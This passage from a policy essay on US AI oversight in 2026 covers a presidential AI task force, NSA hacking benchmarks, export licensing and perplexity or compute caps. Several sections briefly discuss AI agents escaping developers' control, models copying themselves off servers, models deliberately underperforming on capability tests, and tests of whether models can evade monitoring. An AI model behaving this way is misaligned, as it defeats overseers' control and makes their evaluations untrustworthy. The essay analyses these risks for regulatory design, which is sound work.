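On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), another Associated Press story, reports that the task force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The story also lists as members the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026) points out that the appointment added domestic technology and economic policy to Clayton's intelligence duties.

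Clayton's title reflects only part of his background. Before he joined the intelligence world, he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that his task force is looking for ways to use current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. Kupor told Curi that the group might recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies. Its 120 days would end around the start of February 2027, counting from the announcement.

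Its members have different views on regulation. Bessent and Wiles have quietly encouraged some oversight, Curi reports, while David Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael, a task force member, worry that regulation would slow development or reduce competition. Theories of bureaucratic politics would predict a compromise, and the administration seems to have found one in self-policing. In September leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord, which Trump described as "tremendous self-policing", but his administration has not explained how it will check that they comply.

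Kupor and other officials argue that outside audits and reports to company boards carry serious consequences under securities law, comparable to those of traditional regulation. The argument has some merit, particularly for companies that want to sell shares to the public. A company would be in serious legal trouble if it told investors its models were well contained when its own auditors had said otherwise. But securities law mainly punishes misleading investors, so a developer that openly admitted its safeguards were weak, and still found investors, would probably have little to fear from it. The law might also offer little protection to people harmed by an escaped model, since they might not own any shares.

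Intelligence agencies also have limited powers at home. Since 1947 Congress has barred the CIA from police and internal-security work, and other rules restrict what the agencies may collect about Americans. These limits exist for good reasons, but they would make the NSA an awkward choice for inspecting how an American company works. They also help explain why a review in which the NSA plays a large part depends on developers handing over their models.

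### Dangerous abilities and careless developers

Suppose that two American developers train equally capable models. One tests its AI agents on isolated machines, records what they do and can stop them within seconds. The other gives its agents internet access and doesn't check the records until after the weekend. Both models would get the same score on the NSA's benchmark because it measures what a model can do. It doesn't measure how well anyone controls the model, and a failure of control led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

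The order's criminal provisions do not fill this gap. They direct the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. The main federal hacking law applies to people who gain access intentionally, so a developer whose agents got out by mistake would usually have a good defense, however careless it had been.

Defense officials do care about control when they would suffer from losing it. The Navy's reactor program took safety seriously for the same reason. Three days after the June 2 order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI for the military and intelligence agencies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says that the systems these agencies use must be "robust, steerable, controllable" and must preserve clear accountability. The requirement covers models that the government adopts, but not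 models that a developer is still training or uses only for its own research.

The best reply to these objections is that the two kinds of danger overlap. A model that escapes human control would need many of a hacker's skills, such as finding flaws in software, stealing passwords and hiding its tracks. A hacking benchmark therefore identifies many of the models that would be most dangerous if their developers were careless, and a model that cannot break into anything is less of a worry even if its developer is careless.

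The overlap extends to safeguards. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that the same memorandum directs agencies to guard frontier models and data centers from foreign adversaries. Strict limits on what can leave a server would hinder a thief and might also hinder a model trying to copy itself. A careful evaluator also has to consider whether a model is deliberately doing badly on a test, since a low score for hacking could otherwise be misleading. The NSA would therefore have to assess whether a model can be trusted, even for purely defensive reasons.

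The Congressional Research Service adds that companies taking part may face more probing questions about how they built a model, what data they used and what their own testers found. Their answers could reveal a good deal about whether they were careless. The 2024 reporting proposal would have required such answers, but a company can now withhold them by staying out of the review.

This reply is convincing about which models deserve attention but less so about what officials would do next. An evaluator who finds that a model hacks extremely well will usually recommend better filters on users' requests, a shorter list of customers or tighter security around the weights, all of which control people outside the company. The evaluator has much less reason to recommend isolating the company's own test agents, monitoring them, or halting a training run after an alarming result.

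The gap is widest for a model that never reaches a customer. A developer could keep its strongest model in house for a year and use it to write code and train the next one. The government is supposed to get 30 days of access before a developer releases a model to outside partners, so if the developer never shares the model, that access might never begin.

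## Changes that could make a safety goal hold inside a security agency

Congress could leave chip and model controls with the Commerce Department and try to make safety a real part of the department's work, or it could give safety to another body. The case for keeping safety at Commerce is stronger than the records of earlier agencies might suggest.

### Why leave it with the Bureau?

The Bureau of Industry and Security already has authority over exports and investigators who can make arrests. It can also send a type of letter that, in Anthropic's case, arrived about a day after the first complaint. A new agency would need a statute, a budget and staff with security clearances, and developers would keep releasing models while Congress debated its design.

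In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) considers letting CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, decide which models are safe to release. Sexton says this authority would complement the Bureau's control of chips. Government reviewers could also get classified information more easily than private auditors. That access would matter a great deal if the best evidence that a model was dangerous were an intercepted conversation about it between foreign hackers.

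The Bureau's investigators would also be useful. A developer that wanted to hide a large training run would have to hide thousands of chips, and the investigators have experience tracing chips through shell companies, which an office staffed only by model testers would lack.

Supporters can also argue that a security agency needs no new mission to worry about dangerous models, because a model that can break into a power company's network is a security threat whoever trained it. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) adds that hacking suits regulation better than most dangers, because testers can establish fairly objectively whether a model has exploited a flaw. Security also attracts money. The Bureau may get more than $400 million for 2027, while estimates of CAISI's budget range from $10 million to $15 million a year.

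These arguments are convincing for hacking and stolen weights, but much less so for carelessness by developers. The Bureau's main powers depend on an export, which a domestic training run ordinarily does not involve. Its agents could find a hidden data center and still be unable to tell whether the developer had tested its model properly. The June order was quick partly because Commerce Secretary Lutnick did not wait for other departments to review it. Even so, someone who expects very dangerous models within a year or two could reasonably prefer an imperfect office at the Bureau next spring to an excellent agency in 2030.

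### A duty in law and an office to carry it out

A statutory safety duty would mainly widen the legal grounds for denying a license. A department that recommends denial must cite a basis in the law, and a developer's carelessness is not one. If Congress added protection from recklessly trained models to the aims of the Export Control Reform Act, an Energy Department specialist could cite that aim. A statutory duty would also be harder for a president to revoke than the order behind the 2024 reporting proposal, which President Trump revoked.

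Congress would also have to grant a new power over AI training in the United States. The FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, would grant one. As Sexton describes the bill, the government would license private auditors, who would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary about a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. But developers would pay the auditors, and the secretary's department promotes American exports. Sexton also points out that the bill would not require anyone to decide, before a model's release, whether to block it.

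Vague wording could defeat such a duty, as it weakened the Coast Guard's section 888. In a newer example from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), nobody has settled which cyber incidents are "critical" enough to report, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting them. A duty merely to consider safety might be worse, since officials could satisfy it by adding a paragraph to every license file. Congress would also have to let somebody sue, because the Export Control Reform Act shields most of the Bureau's decisions from the kind of lawsuit that changed the Army Corps.

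A separate office with its own budget would address the competition for staff time that the multitask model describes. The Bureau's supply-chain office grew to 104 posts because Congress gave it its own posts, and a safety office could grow the same way. Such an office would not be very expensive. Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped CAISI would cost about $84 million a year, less than half the increase the Bureau has requested for 2027.

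The office would also need its own career path. If the Bureau promotes only people who close big smuggling cases, an ambitious evaluator will ask for a transfer or leave for an AI developer. Senior technical posts and better pay would help, though no agency is likely to match what AI companies offer.

Even a protected office could be too small for its job. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal that CAISI test every frontier model before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would work only if CAISI had the capacity to finish its tests on time. Suppose 20 of CAISI's roughly 30 staff do reviews, and each review takes five people 30 days. CAISI could then handle four models at once, and a fifth developer that applied in the same month could release its model untested.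 Congress could instead make developers wait for the result, but then an underfunded office would delay releases across the industry, and the companies would complain to the White House.

### A vote in license disputes

Giving a safety body a vote alongside Commerce, Defense, State and Energy would address the bargaining between departments. When a license dispute goes to a vote, three of the four departments currently have to agree. With five voters, a majority would still be three, so Energy and the new body would need only one more vote for a safety condition they both supported.

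The seat would be less useful at the first level of the dispute procedure, where the Commerce chair usually decides alone. CAISI is part of Commerce and could hardly appeal against its own department, so the seat would have to go to an outside body. A vote on licenses also wouldn't help with general rules or is-informed letters, which officials issue outside the procedure. The new member might also lose nearly every time, and the Bureau could then tell critics that it had consulted a safety expert.

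### The hydropower precedent

Congress has tried a stronger form of consultation for dam licensing. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission licenses nonfederal hydroelectric projects for up to 50 years at a time, and it traditionally focused mainly on electricity. Other federal agencies are responsible for the fish, forests and parks that the dams affect. In 1986 the Electric Consumers Protection Act required the Commission to give environmental goals the same consideration as electricity, and gave fish and wildlife agencies a stronger role in its decisions.

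DeShazo and Freeman (2005), in *Public Agencies as Lobbyists*, used this case to argue that agencies influence one another much as outside lobbyists do. An agency tends to neglect duties outside its primary mission, but Congress can counter this by giving agencies whose primary mission covers those duties a formal way to press the first agency. The fish and wildlife agencies already cared about salmon and employed biologists who could object to a particular dam, so they did not need the Commission to share their concern.

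Statistical studies of hydropower licensing suggest that Congress made a difference. *Testing theories of agency behavior* (Moore, Maclin and Kershner, 2001) examined 933 recommendations that fish and wildlife agencies made on 72 projects relicensed between 1980 and 1996. It found that the 1986 law substantially changed the Commission's decisions, while the Clinton administration's arrival had a mixed effect. Kosnik's *Balancing Environmental Protection and Energy Production in the Federal Hydropower Licensing Process* used data on nearly 500 licenses issued from 1983 to 2005 and found that legislative and institutional constraints were by far the largest influences on the regulator.

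These results should reassure anyone who thinks a new president can undo everything, but presidents rarely take a personal interest in dam relicensing, and the Commission is independent of the cabinet departments. The 1986 law imposed a duty and strengthened the outside agencies at the same time, and opponents of a license could also go to court, so a later change in decisions does not show how much the lobbying contributed.

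The outside agencies' powers vary. According to a Bureau of Land Management training presentation, the Commission must include the conditions the agencies set under two sections of the Federal Power Act. GAO's *Hydropower Relicensing* (2010) describes these conditions as protecting federal lands and helping fish get past dams. Under two other sections, the agencies can only make recommendations. The Commission may reject these, but it must follow a more formal process to reject those on fish and wildlife.

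For chips, mandatory conditions would be much more valuable than recommendations. An outside body could write a safety condition into an allied company's license, and the Bureau could not remove it. Biologists' recommendations had some influence because the Commission had to answer them, but a Bureau official with a trade deal to protect could probably dismiss a safety recommendation in a one-page reply.

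Mandatory conditions provoke resistance. In 2005 Congress gave parties to hydropower licensing the right to contest the agencies' conditions and propose alternatives. AI companies and allied governments would presumably ask for the same right, and they would have a fair case, since an outside agency does not bear the cost of the conditions it writes. That agency would also need far more staff than CAISI has now. The fish and wildlife agencies could press the Commission because they had their own budgets and years to study a river. A new AI model may be out of date before a study that long is finished.

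### Protected resources and yearly audits

A minimum staffing requirement would help protect safety work from gradual neglect, which is hard to see from outside. Congress could require the Bureau to keep, say, 60 safety reviewers and forbid it from lending them to smuggling investigations. This would avoid one weakness of section 888, which never specified how much work it protected.

Auditors would then have to check more than the number of filled positions. They could compare the safety conditions that reviewers recommended with those in the licenses the Bureau issued. Defense officials discovered only by chance that the Bureau had removed conditions from several licenses, and a yearly comparison would have revealed the removals. The auditors should probably come from GAO, which works for Congress, rather than from the department.

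But audits can lapse or be ignored. Congress ended the required reviews of the Coast Guard's missions after about a decade, and the Commerce Department told GAO in 2025 that it would take no further action on four recommendations. Auditors would also be tempted to check whatever is easiest to count.

### What could officials count?

Two AI companies had the most detailed public argument about such a number in November and December 2026. They argued over limits that developers would set for themselves, and neither proposed that the Bureau enforce them. An agency that wanted a measure would face the same difficulties.

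Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Further training, much of it reinforcement learning, then rewards the model for solving problems and behaving as a useful assistant. If a pretrained model gives the tokens that really come next in a test text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then:

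loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct token a probability of ¼ would have a perplexity of 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity.

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued for perplexity as a shared measure. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman supported the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would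 happen to a company that broke it.

An agency would have good reason to favor perplexity, because a developer can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, or earlier. A limit on perplexity could therefore apply to a model that no customer ever uses, which reviews that begin shortly before release would miss.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on December 4 with his company's figures. He praised loss as a research tool but argued that it makes a poor limit, because loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning and developers can game it. He also argued that a cap would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he said is harder to do safely.

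His best evidence came from OpenAI's models. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a pretraining loss of about 0.90, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of about 0.876 but scored only 137. A limit of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

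Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much a cap would miss. For 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, he predicted capability scores from perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best such models overall. If this pattern held for the leading closed models, a cap would at most halve the pace of progress. He is not sure the pattern would hold, especially once a cap had forced developers to focus entirely on the later stages.

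To show how a developer could game a perplexity limit, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it passes every limit. Less obvious tricks would also work. If the developer of the earlier model, which had a perplexity of 4, trained it to give one token in every hundred a probability of one in ten billion, its loss would rise from 1.39 to 1.60 and its perplexity to about 5. The model would look noticeably weaker, though it might be almost as useful.

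Outside auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, or by briefly retraining the model to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would catch the worst cases, and they still favor the proposal because a flawed limit could be improved later. They also warn that developers could keep discovering better training methods under a cap and then advance very quickly if someone lifted it. Companies are also hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

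Training compute is easier to check. Suppose a data center has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 40 percent of top speed for 30 days. That comes to 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds, or about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A Bureau engineer could verify this from purchase records and electricity use without seeing the model.

But compute is becoming a less reliable guide to capability. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The Bureau's 2024 reporting proposal set its training threshold at that level. The proposal's separate threshold for large clusters might still have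 covered the company, but officials who relied on the training threshold would have missed most of those models.

Another limitation, shared with the NSA's hacking benchmark, is that a careful company and a reckless one could have identical compute and perplexity scores. Better auditing cannot fix this, but the two measures could still help an agency decide which developers to examine.

Counting completed safeguard reviews would come closer to the goal, and there may soon be many of them. The voluntary accord that six AI companies signed in September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. But a hurried review would count as much as a thorough one. If the Bureau had a target of 40 reviews a year, its staff could meet it most easily by reviewing the simplest cases and asking few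 questions.

| Measure | What it would tell officials | How it could mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The scale of a training run | Better methods need less of it |
| Perplexity | How well a model learned in pretraining | It ignores later training, and developers can raise it artificially |
| Capability scores after full training | What the finished model can do | A model may do badly on purpose, and the score comes late |
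| Completed safeguard reviews | That someone examined the developer | Reviewers can rush, or learn to avoid bad news |

A second team could repeat a random sample of the reviews to measure their quality. Suppose the first team finds 20 weaknesses in a developer's safeguards and the second, working independently, finds 15, including 10 that the first team also found. The first team has caught two thirds of what the second team found. If it caught the same share of all the weaknesses, there are about 30. The two teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. The true number is probably higher because both teams will tend to miss the same difficult ones. A team could not improve its score on this measure by finishing sooner, but repeating the reviews would roughly double the cost of each one in the sample.

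Kaplan, too, wants more than a single number. Faisal reports that Kaplan would also look at how capable a model is after full training, whether it can evade a developer's monitoring systems in tests, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would verify the results. The monitoring tests would be most useful to a safety office, because their results depend on the developer's precautions as well as on the model. They would also need experts the Bureau does not have.

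### Safety conditions for allies

The Bureau has more leverage abroad. Suppose a Norwegian company wants 20,000 advanced chips for a data center. The Bureau could license them on the condition that anyone training a frontier model there meets certain safety requirements. The developer would have to give an approved tester a safety plan before training, let the tester examine the model during training, report accidents, and stop if a test showed a specified danger. If the company broke these terms, the Bureau could penalize it and refuse it more chips.

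The Bureau would first have to require a license, since many shipments to close allies do not need one. The condition would also have to bind the data center's customers as well as its owner, because the developer may be renting the chips. The Bureau's influence would be greatest before delivery. Once the chips are in Norway, a company that needs no more of them for two years could refuse to cooperate without losing much, and American inspectors would need Norway's permission to visit.

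Allies would have several reasons to refuse. An American competitor could train the same model without a safety plan or a tester. The Norwegian company would have to reveal its plans to a department that promotes American industry. Norway's government might well ask why the United States would impose rules on Norwegian developers that it had declined to impose on American ones. European officials had already objected to the AI Diffusion Rule, which treated some European Union members worse than others.

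Rasser thinks allies are already working around the United States because its export decisions have become unpredictable and seem increasingly weaponized. A new condition could strengthen that impression even if its purpose was sincere. But the chips are hard to replace, and many allied governments lack the access, compute and cleared experts to examine frontier models themselves. He also argues that a trusted American review could help companies sell their models, much as a standard security approval helped cloud providers sell to federal agencies.

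The fairest solution would be to apply the same conditions at home, which would require a new law. Recognizing allied tests would also help, so that a developer that satisfied Britain's AI Security Institute would not have to be tested again in Washington. Rasser would have allies start with mutual recognition, then agree on common tests, and align their export controls much later. That order makes sense because allies would have helped design the standard before anyone used access to chips to enforce it.

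OpenAI went further in June 2026, calling for an international organization that could help countries slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Such a body would remove the complaint about one-sided American rules, but countries would need much longer to create it than the Bureau would need to write a license condition.

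### A separate agency

The main alternative to reform from within is an independent agency created by statute, proposed by Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group. The agency would grow out of CAISI and have leaders with fixed terms, a protected budget and a duty to publish written findings. It would review frontier models for 30 days before release and could examine an urgent claim within 72 hours, drawing on what it already knew about the model. Its remedies would range from a software patch to a temporary emergency order, and any restriction would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. One objection is that industry would capture the agency or presidents would politicize it. Rasser replies that the present system is already captured, because a private report from one company to a cabinet secretary set off the June shutdown without any published validation.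 He would also stagger the leaders' terms, limit moves between the agency and the industry, use competing outside evaluators, and require Congress to renew the agency by a set date. He argues that its risk of capture would be strictly lower than today's.

"Strictly lower" is probably too strong, because companies would have a permanent agency to lobby and staff to hire away, and their chief executives could still call the president. He is right that written findings and deadlines would make improper influence easier to notice. But he is making the comparison with the June order, and a reformed Bureau with a protected safety office could adopt most of the same safeguards.

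Independence alone would not make the new agency examine how developers train their models. A 30-day review before release could miss a model that a company used only internally, as the current voluntary review could. Other proposals go further. ARI, an advocacy group, wants government examiners to check developers against binding safety standards that officials would update on a fixed schedule. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, wants an independent agency outside the Commerce Department to control the development of dangerous systems.

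The hydropower case suggests that Congress could both create an outside agency and reform the Bureau. The new agency could examine American developers under its own powers and write safety conditions that the Bureau must include in licenses for chip exports. The Bureau would keep issuing those licenses and tracing the chips, which its staff already know how to do.
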